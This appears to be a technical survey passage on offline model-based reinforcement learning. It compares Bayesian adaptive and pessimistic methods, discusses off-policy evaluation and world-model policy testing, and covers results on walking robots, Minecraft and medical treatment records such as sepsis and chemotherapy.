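The agent starts with a prior, which gives each possible environment M a probability before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the dataset D to give a posterior, P(M|D) ∝ P(M) · P(D|M). If J(π, M) is the return of policy π in environment M, the Bayesian agent looks for

max over π of [ average of J(π, M) over M drawn from P(M|D) ]

A worst-case planner such as ROMBRL replaces the average with the minimum over all models that fit the data.

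In a milder version of the stay-or-jump example, a jump is never fatal and always leads back to the same state. Its reward is either always 2 or always 0, and the agent considers the two equally likely. The reward for staying is still 1, and γ is still 0.9. A policy without memory that jumps with probability *q* at every step returns 10(1 + *q*) if the jump reward is 2 and 10(1 − *q*) if it is 0, so it averages 10 whatever *q* is. A policy with memory can jump once and see the reward. It then keeps jumping if the reward was 2, for a return of 20, or stays from then on if it was 0, for a return of 9, so it averages 14.5.

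The worst-case planner never jumps, because staying guarantees 10 and the experiment guarantees only 9. It gives up a possible gain of 10 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

### Side streets and locked doors

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, prove that the best policy for the Bayesian objective generally needs a memory, and that in some problems the best memoryless policy does far worse. The policy doesn't have to remember everything, because the current state and the current weight of each model are enough. After each real transition, the weights change by

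new weight of M ∝ old weight of M · p_M(r, s′ | s, a)

so a model loses weight if it considered the outcome unlikely. In one of their examples, a driver has many records of the main roads and only a few of a side street that may be faster. If one model gives a jam on the side street a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2, a driver who starts with equal weights and meets a jam ends up with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The driver can then double back. A pessimistic agent would never have tried the side street.

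In a second example, an agent is in a room with four doors, and a picture indicates which one is unlocked. A fixed policy that misreads the picture keeps pushing at the same locked door until the episode ends, while an adaptive policy tries another door. In experiments, the adaptive agent often got out even when only one member of its ensemble had read the picture correctly.

Their algorithm, APE-V, keeps an ensemble of value functions instead of dynamics models, so it generates no synthetic transitions. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 79 per cent of new ones, compared with 75 per cent for a pessimistic version. With only 200 training mazes, the figures were 31 and 23 per cent. The gains on D4RL were small, and Ghosh and colleagues suspect this is because those datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses plausible. They also expect no gain in the driving example if the data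 contain no side-street trips.

### An arm nobody pulled

Ni and colleagues returned to dynamics models with Neubay, the method behind the long, unpenalised rollouts described earlier. They first tested the idea on a two-armed slot machine. The dataset held 1,000 pulls of the first arm, which paid 1 half the time, and none of the second. They trained an ensemble of reward models on these data, and the models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the second arm as for the first.

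At test time, each episode lasted 100 pulls, and the second arm's chance of giving a reward ranged from 1 to 99 per cent. With a large enough penalty for disagreement, the agent always pulled the first arm. Without a penalty, it tried the second arm for a while and then settled on the better one. If ten trials are enough to decide, trying the second arm lowers the expected total reward from 50 to about 45 when that arm almost never gives a reward, and raises it to about 99 when it almost always does.

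Here the agent gained from an action with no records, whereas Ghosh and colleagues did not expect a gain from the side street. The difference is probably that an arm has only one unknown, its chance of giving a reward, and the networks' estimates of it fell on both sides of one half. An unseen street has many unknowns, so estimates from networks trained without data on it are less likely to include anything close to the truth.

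### Why the rollouts have to be long

Without a penalty, nothing in the objective holds down the value of the state where a rollout stops. Neubay relies on distance instead. If a rollout runs for *H* steps from a recorded state, the updates along it combine into the target

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ · Q(h_H, π(h_H))

where *h* is the whole history up to that step, because the policy has a memory. The rewards come from the model, and only the last term depends on a value estimate that training may never correct, as at an edge-of-reach state. Suppose that estimate is 100 too high. At γ = 0.99, the excess that reaches the recorded state is 95 after 5 steps, 53 after 64, 8 after 256 and 0.6 after 512.

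The trade helps only if the model's rewards are more accurate than the critic's guess, and in Neubay's tests they usually were. When rollouts stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement, the average score fell from 80.1 to 22.5 on D4RL locomotion and from 64.7 to 16.7 on NeoRL. Stopping at the 99.9th percentile still lowered the D4RL average to 69.6.

### Keeping long rollouts usable

The default rule stops a rollout only when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Disagreement has a long tail even within the dataset, so this maximum is a lenient limit, and a single odd transition can set it. On 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of rollouts reached a length that ranged from 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, or went beyond it. A stopped rollout keeps its final value estimate, whereas MOReL would impose a lasting penalty.

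Unlike MBPO, Neubay uses the same network throughout a rollout. Each network represents one possible world, and the policy can learn to recognise a world only if it stays the same. Ni and colleagues trained 128 networks and kept the 100 most accurate. The average D4RL score fell to 71.6 with 20 networks and to 65.9 with 5.

They also put layer normalisation, which earlier sections described in critics, into the dynamics model:

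predicted next state = s + Wᵀ · ReLU(LN(ψ(s, a)))

Here ψ(s, a) is a list of *k* hidden features, LN rescales it to length √k, ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and W holds the output weights. One step can therefore move the state by at most √k · ‖W‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch its input, and H steps can move it by at most H times that. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, predicted states diverged after about ten steps without normalisation but stayed bounded with it. In the normalised case, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the accumulated error. The stopping rule is still necessary because a bounded prediction can be wrong.

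Neubay also has some caution built in. Its critic uses the lower of two estimates in each target, although replacing that critic with a standard one made little difference. On most datasets, real transitions also carried at least half the weight in training, which Ni and colleagues describe as a softened regulariser.

### Where it works

| Benchmark | Neubay | Best pessimistic model-based method |
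|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL robot hand (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| D4RL AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

Neubay, which uses no uncertainty penalty, comes close to the best pessimistic method on the standard locomotion tasks but falls far behind in mazes, scoring almost nothing in the large ones. The maze data follow narrow corridors, the simulated ant's contacts with the ground and walls are hard to model, and the only reward is at the goal.

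Ni and colleagues sorted the 33 datasets by quality and coverage. Neubay was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 higher-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 higher-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Its clearest success on low-quality data was walker2d-random, where it scored 34.1, compared with a previous best of 27.9. On hopper-random it averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5, so some runs failed.

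Adding a disagreement penalty raised Neubay's score on hopper-medium from 54.2 to 105.8 and on hopper-random from 24.5 to 48.2, though the two tasks needed different penalty weights. The penalty may help partly because a fall ends the hopper's episode, so the agent can't learn from a failed experiment. But walker2d can fall too, and Neubay scored 106.4 on walker2d-medium with no penalty. In the mazes, penalties hurt performance, cutting the average score over the four smaller ones from 43.2 to 12.0 or less.

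These scores are weak evidence that the benefit comes from adaptation after deployment. A version of Neubay without memory averaged 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, only 4.3 points lower than the full version, and 66.8 on NeoRL, 2.1 points higher. Memory was essential only in the four smaller mazes, where the average dropped from 43.2 to 1.3 without it. In a position paper from September 2026, Ni and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks rarely test whether a policy improves through interaction. They propose scoring policies over several episodes in a range of environments, some of which differ from the one that produced the data.

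### When a trial is fatal

Experimenting is harder to justify if the agent can't recover from a bad result. In the milder stay-or-jump example, one trial is worthwhile when the chance *p* that jumps succeed exceeds 1 in 11, since 20*p* + 9(1 − *p*) is then above 10. In the original example, a bad jump ends the episode with nothing, so the agent can't use what it remembers, and *p* has to exceed 1 in 2.

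If the agent's memory carries over between episodes, the average can favour a potentially fatal experiment at much lower odds of success. Suppose the agent treats ten patients in turn, the usual drug is worth 10 to each, and an untried one is worth 20 if it works and 0 if it kills. The objective counts only the expected total, so it favours trying the new drug on the first patient whenever the chance that it works exceeds 1 in 11, even though that patient bears the whole risk.

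The answer also depends on the prior. The recorded stays are equally likely in both worlds of the two-worlds argument, so the posterior odds between the worlds equal the prior odds, however many records there are. An agent jumps if it gives the good world a probability of 0.6, but stays if it gives it 0.4. In Neubay, this probability follows from the networks' architecture, their random starting weights and the decision to count each network equally, rather than being chosen directly.

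A theorem in the Neubay paper slightly reduces the problem. Uehara and Sun's guarantee depends on the worst ratio, over all models, between a model's squared error along a policy's path and its squared error on the data. Ni and colleagues average both errors over the posterior before dividing. Suppose one model, with probability 0.9, has a squared error of 0.01 in both places, and another, with probability 0.1, fits the data perfectly but has a squared error of 1 along the path. The worst ratio is infinite, but the ratio of averages is about 12. However, the theorem needs the data to cover the learned policy as well as the optimal one, while pessimism doesn't need coverage of the learned policy. And if every model in the posterior fits the data perfectly, as the two worlds do, the ratio of averages is infinite too.

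Ni and colleagues reply to the safety objection in their position paper. A Bayesian policy experiments only when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss from gathering it, so a serious enough harm deters it. Any policy may also drift into unfamiliar states after deployment, where one that can correct itself does better. They add that too much caution can make it hard for later training to recover an action that offline training has all but ruled out. They consider adaptability compatible with moderate conservatism, and the Neubay paper recommends restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

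This is a good reply where mistakes are minor and reversible, as when trying a side street. It is much weaker for an untried drug, because a harm deters the policy only if some of its models predict it, and models trained on records without that harm may all miss it. Ni and colleagues list better posteriors among the open problems. They suggest, among other things, taking the prior from a large model trained on many kinds of dynamics, since its training data might include the relevant harm.

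### A belief weighted towards bad outcomes

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines a Bayesian belief with pessimism. Its method, PhyB, draws ten models from a larger pool and, for each state-action pair, ranks them by the value *q* of the next state each predicts. It keeps the five lowest and weights each in proportion to exp(−*q*/λ). The target is the reward plus γ times the weighted average of these values.

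Suppose the ten values are the whole numbers from 41 to 50, with a plain average of 45.5. With λ = 1, PhyB uses 41.5. With the default of 0.33, it uses 41.05, because 95 per cent of the weight falls on the lowest value. The method is close to worst-case planning when the models differ by whole points, and close to an average over the lower half when they nearly agree.

Each round regularises the policy by maximising the estimated value minus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, which keeps single updates small. Lin and colleagues prove that no round lowers the pessimistic objective, but that objective isn't the real return. Their proof that the value updates converge also requires λ to exceed γΔ/(2(1 − γ)), where Δ is the largest gap between the models' values. At γ = 0.99, the default λ meets this condition only if Δ is no more than about 0.007, so the proof probably doesn't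 cover the settings they tested.

PhyB averaged 91.0 over 18 D4RL locomotion datasets. On the 12 that Neubay also used, its scores average 81.7, between Neubay's 80.1 and VIPO's 83.6. PhyB used the same settings for every dataset, whereas Ni and colleagues tuned two of Neubay's settings for each one. Replacing PhyB's weighted average with only one of the five lowest models lowered its score on hopper-medium from 109.4 to 97.6.

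PhyB's policy depends only on the current state, so it can't adapt after deployment. Risking a bad trial is less worthwhile if the policy can't learn from it, which may explain why the two papers give opposite advice about low-quality data. Heavy penalties hurt Neubay on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, while Lin and colleagues recommend more pessimism on such data. Their evidence is thin, however, since lowering λ to 0.2 changed PhyB's scores on the three random datasets by +3.0, −0.1 and −4.8 per cent.

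## Testing a policy before use, and results on robots and in medicine

For most of the scores reported so far, researchers chose the method's settings by running trained policies in the true environment, as Ni and colleagues did for Neubay. A hospital has to use its records to choose the settings and decide whether the resulting policy is good enough, because it can't try twenty candidate policies on patients and keep the best one.

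### Tuning with a few trial runs

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson and colleagues measured how ten methods perform when trial runs are limited. For each method and dataset, they trained 20 policies with randomly drawn settings. They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies, tries them one episode at a time, and deploys the one that looks best. A method's score is the true average return of that policy.

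ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of trials on five of the nine datasets, and IQL did so on four. Outside locomotion, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth and never beat behavioural cloning, however many trials the user had. These methods also normally use the simulator's rule for when an episode ends, which a real user wouldn't have.

Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's dynamics model but trained the policy with ReBRAC. The combination beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets, so the synthetic transitions were only part of the problem.

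They also found that a few extra trials can lead to a worse choice. Some ReBRAC policies on hopper-medium had mediocre average returns, but their best episodes beat those of more reliable policies. For example, suppose one policy always scores 80 and several erratic ones score 100 or 20 with equal probability. A user who runs each policy for one episode and keeps the highest scorer will pick an erratic policy half the time if there is one, 87.5 per cent of the time if there are three, and over 99 per cent of the time if there are seven. More episodes per policy would correct the mistake, but outside a simulator each episode is a real deployment.

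### Estimating a return from records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. Importance weighting does this by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of an episode is

w = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / β(aₜ|sₜ)

where β is the behaviour policy's probability for each action, and the estimate is the average of w times the episode's return. This is correct on average if β is known and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the new one would take.

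Long episodes make importance sampling unreliable. If doctors give drug B one time in ten and the new policy always gives it, a record of a single decision has a weight of 10 if it shows drug B and 0 otherwise. Over five decisions, only one record in 100,000 shows drug B throughout, and its weight is 100,000. A hospital with 10,000 records probably has no such patient, in which case its estimate is 0. If it has one, that patient determines the whole estimate.

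Missing actions are worse, because more records don't help. In the stay-or-jump example, every recorded episode has a weight of 0 for a policy that always jumps, so the estimated return is 0. That happens to be right in world A, but in world B the true return is 20.

Fitted Q-evaluation instead trains a critic for one fixed policy, using the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), and averages its values over starting states. It avoids the product of probabilities, so it handles long episodes better, but it is vulnerable to extrapolation error. If the data contain no jumps, for example, the estimate for a policy that always jumps is whatever value the network happens to assign to "jump".

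*From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies for holding buses at stops, uses less computation by not training a separate critic. It selects settings by the average value that each policy's own critic gives at the end of training. Unless something else limits the critics' estimates, this favours the settings that produce the largest overestimates.

The third approach is to run the policy in a learned dynamics model and average the simulated returns. Any mistake in the model, such as a false reward for jumping, carries over into the estimate, and the test is weakest when the policy was trained in the same model.

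### Model rollouts as a test

In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) nevertheless got useful estimates from model rollouts. Their method, SOReL, runs the policy in every model in an ensemble and takes the median return as its prediction. A wide spread of returns is a warning not to deploy the policy. They also compare the models' prediction error with the disagreement among the models. If the error is much larger, the models are overconfident and the predicted return is suspect.

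On halfcheetah, SOReL's predicted returns were off by 120 on average, against 470 for fitted Q-evaluation. On hopper the errors were 70 and 550. The halfcheetah figures leave out the datasets on which SOReL's own check failed. This is a reasonable way to use a warning, but it makes the average look better. With little data, SOReL tended to predict too low a return, which is safer than predicting too high a one.

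Fellows and colleagues collected these datasets themselves to cover a wide range of behaviour. They concede that the estimates are inevitably biased when coverage is limited. They expect disagreement within the ensemble to reveal this bias, but the networks won't disagree if they share a mistake.

A predicted return only has to rank policies correctly to be useful for choosing settings. Fellows and colleagues tested this on IQL, ReBRAC, MOPO and MOReL with a variant called TOReL. Its predictions correlated strongly with true returns, and to a statistically significant degree, on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks where they also tried standard off-policy evaluation, TOReL achieved such a correlation on six, fitted Q-evaluation on four and importance weighting on one. An online tuner needed between 5,000 and 36,000 environment samples to match TOReL's choices on four tasks, and failed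 to match them on a fifth. A learned model therefore seems to guide tuning better than the older estimators, though it gave no dependable ranking on more than a third of the tasks.

### Two walking robots

In *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained policies on synthetic transitions and ran those policies on two physical robots, the four-legged ANYmal D and the humanoid Unitree G1. The robots' task was to walk and turn at commanded speeds.

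Their dynamics model takes the last 32 steps as input and is trained to predict the next eight from its own earlier predictions. Five output networks share a base, and the reward penalty is λ times the variance of their predictions, much as in MOPO. Rollouts last up to 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. Li and colleagues train the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) rather than SAC because PPO has proved more dependable for legged robots.

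Most of the data came from a simulator. The researchers trained a walking policy there under heavily randomised conditions and kept transitions from various stages of training, which gave broad coverage. They then ran that policy on the real ANYmal robot for about an hour inside a safety boundary and recorded about 200,000 more transitions. The table gives normalised scores on the real robot for policies trained on different mixtures of these data.

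| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that collected the data scored 0.79, so the best mixture gave a clear improvement on a physical machine. A policy trained online in a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88, and the margin over that one is small given a reported spread of 0.03. (The two largest real shares are hard to square with the 200,000 real transitions that the paper describes collecting.)

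Replacing more of the simulated data with real data made the policy worse and more likely to fail. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of failures in the real data. A dynamics model learns little about falling from a robot that rarely falls, whereas a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. The best policy therefore relied on a dataset that already contained much of the dangerous behaviour it had to avoid. This is good evidence for using synthetic transitions when the data has broad coverage, but little evidence about regions without data.

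The result also depended on the size of the penalty, λ. At λ = 1 both robots walked stably. At 0.2 they walked unstably and collided often, although the model predicted high rewards, and at 2 they stood still or barely moved. Choosing λ by predicted reward would have favoured the weak penalties that failed. Tests on the true dynamics revealed the right value, so this work doesn't solve the tuning problem either.

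Li and colleagues tested training without a penalty only in simulation, where it led to falls and collisions on both walking tasks. It did less harm when a robot arm had to reach a target and the data covered the task well.

### Practising in a generated world

Much larger models can generate video of what an agent would see. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes using one to train Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that never played the real video game during training. The dataset was 2,541 hours of human play, recorded as screen images with mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first learned to imitate the players. It then practised in rollouts generated by the model from recorded moments, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation policy.

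The goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 succeeded in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long games, the first time an agent had done so from offline data alone. It made an iron pickaxe, which it needed first, in 29 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for an imitator built on a large vision-language model. The same network also did better with practice in the generated world than with imitation, and the gain was larger for harder items.

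Hafner and colleagues also tested predictions outside the recorded actions. They trained a model on video from all three of Minecraft's worlds, which have different scenery, but on actions from only one. In the other two worlds, the model closed 76 to 80 per cent of the gap between a model trained without actions and one trained with all of them. In an earlier test, a model trained without video of one of those worlds made poor predictions there. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about actions to a world with no recorded actions, but it still needed video of that world. The rules of the game also stay largely the same across the three worlds, whereas a drug's effects at an untested dose may differ from those at tested doses.

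Hafner and colleagues also trained the model on robot recordings, and people could steer the generated robot to pick up objects and move a towel. In that experiment, they tested the generated video but did not train a robot policy.

### Grading robot policies on generated video

Several groups use video models to evaluate policies trained elsewhere. The policy receives a generated image and chooses an action, the video model generates the next image, and a person or another AI model judges whether the robot succeeded.

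*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compared policies' success in generated videos with their success in more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. Across eight policies and five tasks, the two had a strong linear correlation, and the generated videos ranked the policies correctly. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a public leaderboard of real trials, over eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six policies and 540 trials, but its model was given the action sequence from each trial, so the policies did not have to respond to generated images.

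Predicted success rates can be wrong even when their correlation with the actual rates is near 1. Predictions of 10, 20 and 30 per cent for policies that actually succeed 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the time have a correlation of exactly 1. The Gemini team's predictions were too low. Those in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) were slightly too high, and both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks look easier than they were. Since the bias can go either way, a user can't correct for it without real trials. These models are more useful for comparing policies than for showing that one is good enough to use.

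Even a model's ranking of policies can be wrong in unfamiliar environments. A common measure of ranking error is the largest real performance difference between a policy and any other that the model wrongly ranks above or below it, averaged over all policies. A perfect ranking scores 0. When *PolaRiS* (2025) tested a video model on environments outside its training data, the score was 0.22, or an average of 22 percentage points.

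One cause of over-optimism is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe models that show an object rising with the gripper after the gripper has missed it. To reduce such errors, they altered recorded arm movements, generated videos of the results, and trained the model against a network that had learned from human labels to spot defects. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with a visible interaction defect fell from 48 to 6 per cent. But nobody had carried out those movements, so the judges could only say whether a video looked plausible, and a video of a cup staying upright can look natural even when the real cup would have tipped over.

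Generated scenes can also reveal hazards that would be dangerous to stage. When the Gemini team's model simulated a robot that had been told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. Such simulations can help find unsafe behaviour, but they can't show that a policy is safe, because they may miss accidents that would happen in reality. The simulated episodes lasted eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

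None of the policies in these comparisons had been optimised in the model used to evaluate it, so none had been trained to exploit that model's errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the model. A policy trained on synthetic transitions is likely to do both, so the correlation of 0.989 found for policies trained elsewhere may not hold for it.

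### Sepsis as a warning

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, seemed well suited to offline learning because intensive-care units keep detailed records, doctors adjust treatment repeatedly, and survival is a clear outcome. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy learned from such records that chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They used importance weighting on past records to estimate that its choices had a higher average value than the doctors', but no patient in the study received treatment chosen by the policy.

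The AI Clinician makes a decision every four hours, or 18 in three days. If doctors chose the policy's preferred dose half the time, only about one patient in 262,000 would have received it at every step. An estimate for a policy that always gives its preferred dose can therefore depend on only a few patients, even if the hospital has tens of thousands of records.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues described a more alarming failure the same year, in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The data therefore show poor results for aggressive treatment and hardly any results for minimal treatment, so the agent can overestimate the value of minimal treatment, as in the stay-or-jump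 problem.

Pessimism can partly address this problem. Suppose 990 very sick patients received aggressive treatment and half survived, while ten received minimal treatment and seven survived. An agent that trusts averages would choose minimal treatment. The count-based penalty of Rashidinejad and colleagues lowers the scores to about 0.45 for aggressive treatment and 0.23 for minimal treatment, so the agent sensibly chooses aggressive treatment.

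But suppose the records leave out something the doctors could see, and the patients who received little treatment were less ill than their charts suggest. The records would then make withholding treatment look better than it is. More records of the same kind would shrink the penalty without removing this bias, so the agent would eventually prefer to withhold treatment. Every dynamics model trained on those records would learn the same bias, and the synthetic patients it generated would also appear to do well with little treatment.

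### A learned model of chemotherapy patients

The master's thesis *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (Shiranthika, 2021) applied synthetic transitions to real clinical records. It combines MOPO and CQL to recommend drug doses for colon cancer based on patient data including tumour size, side effects and other illnesses. The thesis concludes that the system suits chemotherapy scheduling and could support junior oncologists.

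Its evaluation, which includes no trial on patients, is much weaker than that conclusion requires. It compares recommended doses with those patients actually received, and reports quantities such as the dynamics model's prediction error and the critic's estimated value for starting states. A recommendation that matches the recorded dose shows that the system can imitate the oncologist. If the doses differ, the recommended one might be better or worse, but the record can't show which because the patient never received it. A high value from the critic doesn't show that the recommended dose is better either, for the reasons that apply to fitted Q-evaluation.
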